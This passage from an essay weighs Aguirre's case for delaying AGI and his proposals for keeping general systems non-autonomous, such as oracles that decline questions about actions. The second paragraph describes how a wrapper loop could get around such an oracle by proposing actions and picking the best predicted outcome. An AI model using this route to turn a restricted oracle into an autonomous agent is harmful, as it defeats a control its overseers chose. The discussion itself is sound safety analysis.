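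Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by waiting to build AGI. Some of the most useful systems are narrow and need little computation. He notes that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. He concedes that curing every disease would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that people can still build AGI later if someone finds a safe way, whereas they may not be able to undo a disaster. This argument is persuasive if the risk is as high as he believes, but less so to someone who expects the risk to be small, or who is ill now and can't wait.

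Aguirre also acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The second suggestion would stop Tallinn's loop in its simplest form, because the oracle would refuse to name an action. But a slightly longer loop could generate possible actions itself, ask the oracle what would happen after each, and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This would take many more questions, so a cap on computing speed would slow the loop down.
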